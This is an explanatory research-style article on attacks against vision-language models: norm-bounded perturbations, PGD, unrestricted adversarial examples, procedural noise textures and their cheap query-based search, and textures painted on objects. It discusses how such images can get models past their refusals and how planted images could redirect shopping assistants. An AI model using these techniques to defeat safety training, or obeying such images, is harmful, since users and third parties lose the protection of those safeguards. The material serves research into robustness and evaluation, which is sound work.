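# Texture-Based and Other Non-Norm-Bounded Attacks on Vision-Language Models

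## What is a norm-bounded attack on a vision-language model?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. A norm-bounded attack changes an image's pixels to make the model give an answer its developers did not want. The size of the change, measured by a mathematical norm, must stay within a fixed limit. The altered image usually looks the same as the original to a person. Researchers have tested image classifiers this way since about 2013 and later applied the method to VLMs.

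Real attackers can ignore the limit. They can lay a pattern over a surface or turn a photograph into a charcoal drawing, which changes the pixel values much more than the usual test allows. To tell whether such changes expose failures that the usual test misses, we need to know what that test permits and what counts as a failure.

### From pixels to an answer

A colour image is a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. In Qwen2.5-VL, for example, an open-weight model family from Alibaba, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors. It splits the image into patches with a stride of 14 pixels, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). A small two-layer network, the projection, then merges groups of neighbouring patch vectors and converts them to the length of the language model's word vectors. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the converted vectors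 as entering the language model's context like the vector of any other token (a word or piece of a word). The language model attends to image and text together and writes its answer one token at a time.

Qwen3-VL, the next generation, keeps these parts and also sends features from three depths of the encoder straight into the first three layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The number of vectors grows with the size of the image. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) count 256 vectors for a 512-by-512 image in the 8-billion-parameter version.

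Most developers now train the encoder and language model together. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) returns to an older method that trains only the projection between them. It finds that a projection with 50 million parameters can connect a 400-million-parameter encoder to GLM-5.2, a frozen 743-billion-parameter language model trained only on text.

This path is useful to an attacker because it is continuous. The attacker can use calculus to compute how a tiny change in one pixel value changes the probability of each possible next token. Text is much harder to attack this way because words are discrete. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason why gradient-based attacks work less well on language models than on images.

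### Refusal

After pretraining, a language model will continue almost any text, including a request for something dangerous, so developers add safety training. They show the model harmful requests paired with replies that decline. They often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which a person or a second model scores the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. After a harmful request, the trained model is more likely to begin a refusal than an answer, but no hard rule prevents it from answering. A refusal failure is a harmful request that the model answers even though its safety training should make it decline.

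Much of this training has used text, though the evidence for that is mostly indirect. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) describes a common sequence in which developers extensively safety-align the language model, then disrupt that alignment by adding vision. *Text2VLM* (2025) found that models from two open families, LLaVA and VILA, refused harmful prompts less often in multimodal form than as plain text, although on several of its datasets they refused poorly in text as well. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a text-only distillation stage and a filter that removes potentially harmful training pairs. It describes no stage that specifically teaches refusal on images, but it may have omitted such work.

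A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in one format may not refuse them in another. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists poor generalisation to less-used languages and domains as a weakness of safety fine-tuning. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested VLMs more directly in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, using 15,401 matched pairs of harmful requests that differed only in whether they asked for a written answer or for a point or box on the image. Averaged over five VLMs, refusal rates were 31 to 59 percentage points lower for the point or box, depending on the domain.

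Attaching an image can also increase refusals. Zhang and colleagues attached a blank white canvas to 100 harmless prompts that sounded sensitive. Refusals rose from 12% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 12% to 46% for GPT-4o mini, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate barely changed. On harmful prompts, the same canvas made models somewhat safer. Comparing "text only" with "text plus altered image" therefore mixes the effect of the alteration with the effect of attaching any image. A blank-image control, which pairs the same request with an uninformative picture, separates the two.

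### Norms and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that the model errs, even though the change should not affect the right answer. In the classic version, the altered image must look indistinguishable from a natural one. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, acknowledge that this requirement depends on human perception and is hard to define rigorously, so they use a norm instead, as most of the field did.

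Write δ for the list of changes, one entry for each number in the image. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, and the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The budget ε is the largest norm the attacker's perturbation may have. If x is the unaltered image, the attacker may use any image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Under the L-infinity norm, these images form a box around x, and each pixel value can change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change. Under the L2 norm, they form a ball, so a large change to one value leaves less room to change the rest.

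Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. It has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. A common L-infinity budget is 8/255, which Rando and colleagues give as their example of a simple threat model. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the budget lets every value move by eight of those levels, about 3% of the full range. If all of them move as far as they can, the L2 distance is

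√150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 388 × 0.0314 ≈ 12.2

and no image in the box lies further from the reference than that. For scale, the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one is 388.

A change to an image can be small in one norm and large in the other. Suppose an attacker changes only a 7 by 7 block of pixels, turning it from black to white. That changes 147 values by 1 each, for an L2 distance of about 12.1, which is within an L2 ball of radius 12.2. But the change has an L-infinity norm of 1, almost 32 times the budget of 8/255. A claim that a model withstands "norm-bounded" attacks therefore means very little without the norm and the budget.

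### Projected gradient descent

The box contains too many images to try them all, so attackers search it with gradients. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made central to its account of robustness. The attacker first chooses a loss, a number that scores the model's output and that the attack tries to raise. One round of the attack runs as follows.

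1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each of the 150,528 values, it gives the direction in which a tiny change raises the loss.
2. Step: move every value a small fixed amount in its own direction.
3. Project: if the new image has left the permitted set, replace it with the nearest image inside the set.

In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the projection,

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)) )

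Under L-infinity, the projection clips each value to the allowed range. With a budget of 8, a value that starts at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale has to stay between 92 and 108. With steps of 3, it goes to 103, then 106, then 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. Under L2, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation by a common factor to fit the budget. Under both norms, the attacker also keeps every value within the valid pixel range, and repeats the step and projection until the loss stops rising.

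PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the set. To test how far short it might fall, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence about the small classifiers of handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs that they studied, but weaker evidence about a VLM, where the loss is computed through a far larger network that produces free text.

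### What the attacker wants and knows

The choice of loss depends on the attacker's purpose, and with VLMs two purposes are easily confused. One is to make the model misread the image, so that it describes a street as a beach or gives the wrong answer to a question about a chart. The other is to make it answer a request it should refuse. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) formulates these as separate optimisation problems under the same norm constraint. The first pushes the output away from the true answer or towards a chosen false one, and the second raises the probability of harmful content. Of the 65 studies whose experiments the survey tabulates, 20 mainly target correctness and 21 mainly target safety.

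An attack's success at making a model misidentify an image is poor evidence that it will make the model comply with requests it should refuse, and vice versa. For example, a model can mistake a cat for a dog and still refuse every dangerous request.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has access to the model's weights and gradients, which PGD needs. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs, as a customer of a commercial service does. An attacker without gradients can build the attack on a different model and try it on the target. If it works there too, the attack is said to transfer. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, gave an early demonstration of transfer in which the goal was to make VLMs misread images. They picked a target sentence unrelated to the photograph, then perturbed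 the photograph within a small budget until the pair scored highly on a public encoder such as CLIP, which scores how well images and texts match. With one version of CLIP, the average score rose from 0.14 to 0.57. Images generated from the target sentences scored only 0.31, so by CLIP's measure the perturbed photographs matched the sentences better than images made to depict them.

They then showed these images to VLMs whose gradients they had not used, including LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, and got responses close to the target. Repeated queries improved the result further, because an attacker can estimate the gradient from outputs alone by adding random noise to the image and observing how the answer changes. How well an attack transfers depends heavily on how similar the two models are. Black-box settings are now studied more often than white-box ones. Of the 65 works in the survey by Jain and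 colleagues, 36 study black-box settings and 16 assume white-box access.

### Attack success rate

Researchers usually measure attacks on refusal by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a response judged harmful. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, send 100 harmful prompts and use an automatic classifier to judge the responses. On one set of harmful prompts, their blank canvas lowered ASR by 5 to 18 percentage points.

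The definition leaves unstated two choices that can outweigh the effect under study. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine both in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The first is the number of tries. If a prompt has a 1% chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is about 98% (1 − 0.99³⁹²). The researchers resampled answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model with a reputation for caution, 50 times per prompt at a setting that makes its output very random. Without any attack, the share of prompts with at least one success reached 83%.

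The other choice is the judge. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. In their example two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates come out at 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two. The same can happen with two attacks on one model, if one of them tends to produce garbled answers that the judge takes for compliance. So a higher ASR for a textured image than for a norm-bounded one means something only if both had the same requests, the same number of tries and a judge that errs alike on both.

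### Why norm bounds became standard

A norm bound defines in advance exactly which changes an attacker may make to an image. Checking whether an image obeys it takes one line of arithmetic and no human raters. Two groups that report results at 8/255 on the same images allow the same changes, whereas two groups that each invent their own patterns or disguises may not. The bound therefore removes one large source of disagreement, though it does not set the number of tries or the choice of judge.

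A norm bound also makes it possible to prove that a model is robust. Mądry and colleagues framed defence as training a model to keep its loss low at the worst point of the permitted set. If the loss is low everywhere in the set, no permitted attack works, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Zhang and Evans use a stricter notion, certified robustness, which requires a mathematical proof that the set around a given image contains no adversarial example. Such proofs need a set with a definite boundary. They have also required a lot of computation. For the method that Zhang and Evans built on, the computation grew, in the worst case, with the square of the network's size, and their experiments used small classifiers.

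Researchers who used norm bounds knew that the bounds were a simplification. Zhang and Evans say that Lp distances do not adequately measure perceptual similarity. Rando and colleagues treat robustness within the bound as necessary but not sufficient, and they argue that researchers still largely cannot achieve even this modest goal after a decade of work.

They also point out that an attacker who wants the model to misread an image has to stay near the reference image, because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack. The norm bound roughly guarantees that the right answer has not changed. An attacker trying to get past a model's refusals doesn't need that guarantee and loses nothing by exceeding the bound, because a harmful answer is a failure whatever image came with the request.

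## What lies outside a norm bound?

Almost every possible image lies outside the norm ball around a given photograph. The ones an attacker can use have little in common, and include a street sign with stickers on it, a photograph with shifted colours, and a picture that a computer generated from scratch. Researchers who study such attacks need a definition of an adversarial example that doesn't rely on a norm, and they have proposed several. These differ mainly on whether they allow changes that a person would notice.

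### Perturbation-based and unrestricted examples

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, gave one definition with a norm and one without, both for image classifiers. Let f be the classifier. Let o be an "oracle" that stands for human judgement and gives the true label of any image in O, the set of images that look realistic to people. T is a set of test images inside O. An image x in O is a perturbation-based adversarial example if T contains an image x′ such that

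‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x)

In words, the classifier labels the test image correctly, the nearby image has the same true label, and the classifier gets the nearby image wrong. An unrestricted adversarial example is any x in O for which

o(x) ≠ f(x)

Every perturbation-based example is also unrestricted, because the first definition includes the condition o(x) ≠ f(x), which is all the second requires. The converse is false, since the classifier may also mislabel an image that is far from every test image. The second definition doesn't require an attacker, so an ordinary photograph that the classifier mislabels satisfies it.

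Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, keep the second condition but widen O to all images with a recognisable class, realistic or not. This matters for changes of style, because a charcoal drawing of a cat is recognisable but doesn't look like a photograph.

An attacker who can choose any image can also use a norm-bounded attack, because the set of all images includes those within the bound. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses this kind of reasoning to check experiments. If a model appears more robust against a strictly more powerful attacker, which the paper calls hardness inversion, the evaluation was probably incomplete, for example because the search got stuck. So if an unlimited attack succeeds less often than PGD does inside a small box, the search was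 probably weak, and the result is not evidence that the images outside the box are safe.

Both definitions are about labels, so they need adapting for refusal. When a text request is harmful on its own, the model should decline it whatever image comes with it. The counterpart of the unrestricted set is then every image for which the model answers the request. Deciding whether an image belongs to this set requires judging the model's answer, but not what the image shows. The decision is harder when the meaning of the request depends on the image, as in a question about how to make the object shown, because changing the image can make a harmful request harmless.

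### Adding a test of imperceptibility

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, give a narrower definition. They start with a real image x that the model labels correctly and apply some transformation that no Lp limit on pixels describes. The result x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

1. The label that people most often give x′ is the one they most often give x.
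2. The model gives x′ a different label.
3. People's average rating of how modified x′ looks is within a tolerance Δ of their average rating for real images.

This definition excludes the images that Song and colleagues generated from scratch, because they have no original. It would almost certainly also exclude a photograph redrawn in charcoal, since viewers can see that it differs from the original. "Unrestricted" can therefore describe an attacker who must avoid notice or one who has no reason to avoid it. The second meaning better fits most attacks on refusal.

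Fazlija and colleagues then tested six published attacks against the third condition. Three of them recolour a photograph. The simplest, SemAdv, shifts hue and saturation without changing brightness, while NCF and cAdv recolour separate regions. The other three rebuild the photograph with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image step by step, and steer the result towards an image that the classifier mislabels. The researchers ran the attacks on a classifier trained to withstand L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, starting from 2,966 photographs that it labelled correctly.

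The 346 participants who passed checks of colour vision, comprehension and attention each rated 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The researchers used an equivalence test because failing to find a difference with an ordinary significance test does not show that two sets of images look alike. An attack passes only if the data rule out a difference of more than 0.2 points, in either direction, between the average ratings of real and altered images.

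None of the six attacks passed. The gaps between real and altered images ran from 1.1 to 2.7 points. NCF had the largest gap and fooled the classifier on 92% of the photographs, while AdvPP, one of the diffusion attacks, had the smallest and fooled it on 8%. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success does not correlate with its imperceptibility. Their figures look more like a trade-off, since the rank correlation between success and gap size is about 0.7, but six attacks are too few to establish that the two are correlated.

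This is good evidence that attentive viewers can notice these attacks. It is weaker evidence about everyday viewing, because the participants knew some images were altered and were looking for signs of it. The attacks may also have needed larger changes to fool the hardened classifier than they would to fool an ordinary one.

### What limits the attacker instead

Attacks outside a norm bound differ in what, if anything, still constrains the image.

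| Limit | Images the attacker may use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A region | The original, with any pixel values inside a chosen area | A sticker or printed patch |
| Transformation parameters | The original after a named operation, within a range of settings | Rotation, new lighting, bending |
| A perceptual distance | Images that a trained comparison model scores as close to the original | A photograph altered within an LPIPS budget |
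| A generative model | Whatever the generator can produce | A synthetic handwritten digit |
| Nothing | Any image | A picture made from scratch |

A small patch can exceed an L-infinity limit and still satisfy a limit on the number of changed pixels (the L0 norm). Gilmer and colleagues observe that a well-known attack with stickers on stop signs is "small" only in the L0 sense, since anyone can see the stickers.

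A rotation has one parameter and a shift has two, whereas an attacker who changes pixels directly can adjust 150,528 values separately in a 224-by-224 image. Rotations and shifts can still change nearly every value. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two thumbnail photographs that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models hardened against L-infinity changes remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts.

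Procedural textures, patterns computed from a formula with a few settings, also belong with the transformations, but they can fall inside a norm bound. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) cites an L-infinity change of 16/255 that made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. A texture-based attack is therefore outside the bound only if its pattern is strong enough.

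A perceptual distance can replace the norm in setting an attack's budget. The best-known one, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), passes both images through a trained vision network and adds up the weighted differences between their activations at several layers. Its developers fitted the weights to people's judgements about which of two distorted images looked closer to an original. Such distances may still be unreliable on adversarial images. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 automatic measures with their participants' ratings, and even the best, TOPIQ, rarely reached a correlation of 0.3.

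An attacker using a generative model searches through the images the model can make. Song and colleagues trained a generator to turn a list of random numbers into an image of a chosen digit. They then adjusted the numbers until the target classifier misread the digit, while requiring a second classifier to keep recognising it. Five paid workers labelled each image, and their majority vote counted as the correct label.

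Song and colleagues tested generated images of digits on two classifiers with certified robustness at an L-infinity budget of 0.1. For the stronger classifier, a proof guaranteed that no attack within the budget could succeed on more than 5.8% of images. They kept only generated images that the classifier misread, and people saw the intended digit in 88.8% of these. The two percentages can't be compared directly, because the first limits how often attacks succeed and the second is a share of the classifier's errors. Song and colleagues also say that the result does not break the certified defence, because it never covered these images. The experiment does show that recognisable digits that fool the classifier are easy to find outside the certified region.

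Dunn and colleagues changed the generator itself, rewarding it during training for realistic images that the target model misclassified. People saw the intended digit in 80% of the images made to cause any error in a certified classifier. The researchers also measured the L-infinity distance between ten of their most natural-looking digits and every training image. The smallest distance was 0.838, compared with about 0.1 for a typical norm-bounded attack.

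An attacker with no limit can compose an image from scratch, without an original or a generator. Email spammers did this long before the work on VLMs. Gilmer and colleagues show a spam advertisement whose sender composed the whole picture to get past a filter, so there was no starting image to measure a distance from.

### Pixel distance and visual similarity

Pixel distance can be a very poor measure of how different two images look, which makes a norm bound a more serious simplification. Consider a 224-by-224 image of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting it sideways by one pixel turns every black column white and every white column black. The picture looks the same, but all 150,528 values change by 1, so the L-infinity distance is 1 and the L2 distance is about 388. These are the largest distances possible between images of this size, the same as between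 solid black and solid white. A plain grey rectangle with no stripes is only half as far from the original, at an L2 distance of about 194, because each value changes by 0.5.

The stripes are an extreme case, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar and a shift changes them less. But Gilmer and colleagues point out that moving a typical image by one pixel is subtle to a person and large in any Lp norm. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an example in which a handwritten digit is closer to examples of other digits than to a noisy copy of itself under the L0, L1 and L2 norms. L-infinity does better on this example, which is one argument for using it.

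Sharif and colleagues distinguish whether closeness under a norm is necessary for two images to look alike from whether it is sufficient. It isn't necessary, because a rotated or shifted image can look like the original and still fall outside the bound. If closeness were sufficient, every image inside the bound would look like the original. They tested this with 399 participants, who saw either unaltered thumbnails, versions altered to fool only a classifier, or versions altered to fool people as well. The changes were similar in size in both altered sets.

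| Norm and size of change | Unaltered | Made to fool the classifier | Made to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are participants' average accuracy in naming the digit or object. For L0, a team member edited digits by hand and changed what nearly everyone read. The same bound can therefore include both images that look unchanged and images that show something else. The result depends on the budget. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 is about three times the common 8/255, and Sharif and colleagues accept that lower thresholds might make it impossible to fool people.

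Replacing the norm with another similarity measure doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Sharif and colleagues also looked at the structural similarity index (SSIM), a score of at most 1 that compares local patterns in two images. A portrait of the actress Judi Dench scored 0.95 against a version with the face of the actor Daniel Craig, but only 0.87 against a copy with random noise added.

Tramèr and colleagues show that a poorly chosen bound can damage a defence. They altered handwritten digits within a fixed budget until people read a different digit, then checked whether a model's answer changed to match. One model was proven to keep the correct answer on 87% of test images under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On 50 examples that one of the researchers had edited by hand within that budget, the model agreed with people only 12% of the time. For automatically generated examples,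 the figure was 63% in the main results, although the paper's introduction gives 60%. The proof was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed that the model would keep its original answer, which had become wrong for many of these images.

The model was too insensitive, and training for robustness seems to make this worse. All the robust classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues tested agreed with people less often on such images than an undefended classifier did. The evidence comes from small black-and-white images of digits and a very large perturbation budget. The team chose digits because no other vision task yet had models with strong robustness, and they expect the same trade-off elsewhere once such models exist.

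They also prove that a perfect distance would be very hard to build. Suppose some distance always placed two images with the same true label closer together than two images with different labels. One labelled example of each class would then be enough to classify any new image correctly, by giving it the label of its nearest example. Building such a distance is therefore at least as hard as solving the classification task. The proof does not rule out imperfect distances that are better than L2.

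### Who supplies the image and who has to be deceived

Sharif and colleagues give the usual reason for wanting attacks to be imperceptible: a person who recognises an attack can often stop it. That assumes a person is looking and wants to stop it. Gilmer and colleagues ask when this is true, and distinguish attackers by what they may submit:

- An indistinguishable perturbation starts from an image the attacker did not choose, and people must be unable to detect any change.
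- A content-preserving perturbation also starts from a given image, and may change it visibly as long as the content survives.
- A non-suspicious input can be anything that looks real to a person.
- A content-constrained input can be anything that carries a required payload, such as an advertisement.
- An unconstrained input can be anything at all.

They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the first of these and found no compelling example. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, because it gives them deniability or lets an attack work for longer, but they can usually use a more visible attack if necessary. In one of the cases they consider, a person illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright check. The streamer can crop the video or film it off a television screen, because the viewers want the attack to succeed.

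Gilmer and colleagues wrote before today's VLMs existed, but their argument applies well to a user who wants a forbidden answer. The user chooses the image, types the request and reads the reply. No one else needs to look at the image, so a garish texture is no drawback. If the request refers to something in the image, the image must still show it, but that is a far looser limit than 8/255. A service might scan uploads or suspend accounts, which gives the user some reason to be discreet, but the text of a harmful request is likely to attract attention however ordinary the image looks.

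A third party who plants an image may need it to look ordinary. Suppose someone posts a product photograph meant to make other people's shopping assistants produce abusive text. Shoppers who see an obvious pattern in the photograph could report it, so the attacker needs an image that doesn't look suspicious. It doesn't have to be close to any original, because the shoppers have never seen one. A patterned tablecloth under the product might do. An attacker who alters an image that people already know well, such as a company's logo, comes closest to the standard rules. If an automated agent reads the page and no person ever looks at it, the image doesn't even need to look ordinary.

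### The case for keeping a boundary

Unrestricted sets are harder than norm balls to define, to compare results on and to prove things about, however unrealistic norm balls may be. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* describes adversarial stickers, fake eyeglasses and 3D-printed objects as difficult to specify mathematically. Dunn and colleagues point out that an attacker who goes beyond the test set has no labels for the new images, so someone has to establish what each one shows.

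Testing whether people can spot altered images usually means paying participants. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that studying one attack this way costs about £215. They also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for about $5. GPT-4o flagged most of the altered images for five of the six attacks but only 29% of those from AdvPP, which people also found hardest to spot.

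The labelling problem is smaller for refusal, as long as the request is harmful on its own. Comparison remains difficult, and certification is harder still, since a proof would have to cover every image the model can accept. Testing a large sample can't replace that proof. Dunn and colleagues retrained a classifier on 80,000 generated images per round, and after 30 rounds a freshly tuned generator could still fool it.

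A family of image changes with only a few parameters avoids part of the problem. A tester can state a range of rotations from −30 to 30 degrees, and anyone can repeat the test in one-degree steps with 61 images. A tester can do the same for a texture by publishing its formula and the range of each setting. The test could still miss a failure between two steps, and the result covers only that family, so an attacker can switch to another.

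## How are adversarial textures made?

An adversarial texture is a surface pattern chosen or optimised to make a model err. An attacker can compute the pattern from a formula, optimise it to cover a particular object, or take it from another picture. Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers, so the early results concern wrong labels rather than refusal.

### Perlin noise

Film studios need a way to create irregular-looking surfaces, such as marble and cloud, without an artist painting every detail. Ken Perlin's noise function, from the 1980s, became a standard way to compute them. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) used it to attack classifiers.

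1. Lay a square grid over the image and give every grid point a gradient, which is an arrow of length 1 in a pseudo-random direction.
2. For each pixel, take the four corners of the grid square around it. Each corner contributes the dot product of its arrow with the displacement from the corner to the pixel. This is positive on the side the arrow points towards and negative on the other side.
3. Blend the four contributions according to where the pixel lies in the square. The weights follow the curve s(t) = 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³, which rises from 0 to 1 and is flat at both ends, so no seams show between squares. Call the result p(x, y).
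4. Add up several layers of this noise, called octaves, each on a grid twice as fine as the last. With Ω octaves and grid spacings λ₁ and λ₂, the sum is

S(x, y) = Σ p(2ⁿ⁻¹x/λ₁, 2ⁿ⁻¹y/λ₂), for n = 1 to Ω

5. Colour the result with a sine wave:

G(x, y) = sin(2πφ · S(x, y))

Before the last step, the noise varies smoothly. The sine turns it into light and dark bands, like contour lines on a map, and a higher φ makes the bands thinner. The whole pattern depends on four numbers: the two grid spacings, the number of octaves and φ.

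### Gabor, Simplex and Worley noise

Gabor noise, which Co and colleagues also tested, starts from a small stamp and has no grid. The stamp is a patch of stripes that fades with distance from its centre:

g(x, y) = e^(−πσ²(x² + y²)) · cos[(2π/λ)(x cos ω + y sin ω)]

Here σ sets how quickly the stripes fade, λ sets their spacing, and ω sets their direction. The program places copies of the stamp at random points and adds them together. A fourth setting controls how many directions the stripes run in. Gabor noise gives more precise control over the spacing and direction of stripes than Perlin noise does.

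*On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2021) added two more formulas, Simplex noise and Worley noise. Simplex noise is a variant of Perlin noise that uses a grid of triangles instead of squares. It takes less computation and avoids the visible grid-aligned patterns that Perlin noise can have. Worley noise scatters points over the image and shades each pixel by its distance to the nearest point, which produces a pattern of cells.

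### One pattern for many images

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that makes a model err on many different images. Earlier researchers had computed such patterns from a model's weights. Co and colleagues noticed that these patterns looked like procedural noise, so they tested such noise directly, without access to the weights. They generated 1,000 Perlin and 1,000 Gabor noise patterns with random settings and added each to 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. The L-infinity budget was 16/255, twice the common 8/255.

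The table gives the results for one Perlin pattern on five classifiers.

| Classifier | Errors without the pattern | Errors with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% |

The right-hand column includes photographs that the classifier already got wrong, so the pattern's own effect on VGG-19 is closer to 57 percentage points than 87. The pattern was also unusually effective, since no other Perlin pattern did better on Inception v3. On that network, the median Perlin pattern produced an error rate of 57.7%, the median Gabor pattern 49.1%, and random noise with the same budget 27.0%. The arrangement of the changes therefore strongly affects the error rate, even when their maximum size is fixed.

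The network in the last row had extra training on images from gradient-based attacks. This helped, but the Perlin pattern still more than doubled its errors. Co and colleagues found that patterns with wider bands worked better against this network, and they suggest that its training had mostly covered fine-grained noise.

Yan and colleagues tested Simplex and Worley noise on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with L-infinity budgets of up to 0.0465, or about 12/255. At the largest budget, VGG-19 mislabelled 61.2% of images with their best Simplex pattern and 62.1% with Worley noise built from 100 points. They report that both beat Perlin noise, but they fixed most of the Perlin settings in advance, so a search might have found a stronger Perlin pattern.

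They also compared their patterns with 14 universal perturbations that other methods had optimised on neural networks. At a budget of 0.04, Worley noise reached 56.0% on VGG-19, while the best of the 14 reached 54.3%. The gap is small, but the Worley pattern needed no model, training data or gradients.

### Why a search over textures is cheap

Perlin noise gives the attacker only four values to choose, compared with 268,203 when changing every pixel of an image for Inception v3. The attacker can therefore try different settings and observe the model's output, without needing gradients.

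Co and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to choose the Perlin settings. The method fits a statistical model to the results of the settings tried so far. This model predicts how well untried settings will work and how uncertain each prediction is. The method then tries the setting with the highest expected improvement, updates the model and repeats. The table compares this search with random Perlin settings and with a "bandit" attack that estimates gradients from queries and can change any pixel. All three attacked Inception v3 with a budget of 16/255, and the success rates exclude photographs that the classifier already got wrong.

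| Search | Most queries allowed per image | Success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin, random settings | 1,000 | 91.6% | 36.3 |
| Perlin, Bayesian | 100 | 91.6% | 7.0 |
| Perlin, Bayesian | 1,000 | 92.8% | 8.4 |
| Bandit | 100 | 36.7% | 29.0 |
| Bandit | 1,000 | 73.6% | 224 |
| Bandit | 10,000 | 96.9% | 888 |

With ten times as many queries, the Bayesian search gained only about one percentage point. Co and colleagues think that it had reached the limit of what Perlin noise can express. If the attacker uses whole-number settings and keeps the arrows fixed, the Perlin formula can produce only about 107 million patterns for an image of this size. The number of possible perturbations within the budget has more than 400,000 digits. Almost all of them lie outside the formula's range, so searching over its settings can't find them. The bandit attack can reach them,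 and with enough queries it overtook the Perlin search.

A small family of textures also gives the attacker little control over which error the model makes. One Gabor pattern made the model label 38% of the misclassified photographs "window screen", but this was unusual. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, the most common wrong label applied to no more than a tenth of the photographs. Four settings would probably be far too few to make a VLM produce a particular sentence, but getting it to stop refusing is easier because many different answers would count.

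An attacker trying to overcome a model's refusals may still need more than seven queries. Co and colleagues' Bayesian search used the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, because a right-or-wrong result gives the search too little guidance. A chat window shows little more than whether the model refused, so the attacker would have to score how close each reply came to complying, or choose settings at random.

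### Textures painted on objects

An attacker who paints a real object doesn't control how others photograph it. A perturbation that works on one image often fails when the camera moves or the light changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, addressed this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises the average result over many views.

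Let x be the object's original texture and x′ the attacker's version. Let t be a random view, meaning a function that takes a texture and renders the object from some angle and distance, against some background. If y is the label the attacker wants, EOT looks for the x′ that maximises

E[ log P(y | t(x′)) − c · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

where E is the average over views. The first term rewards a high probability for the chosen label. The second penalises visible changes of colour, with c as its weight. LAB is a way of encoding colours in which distances roughly match the differences people see.

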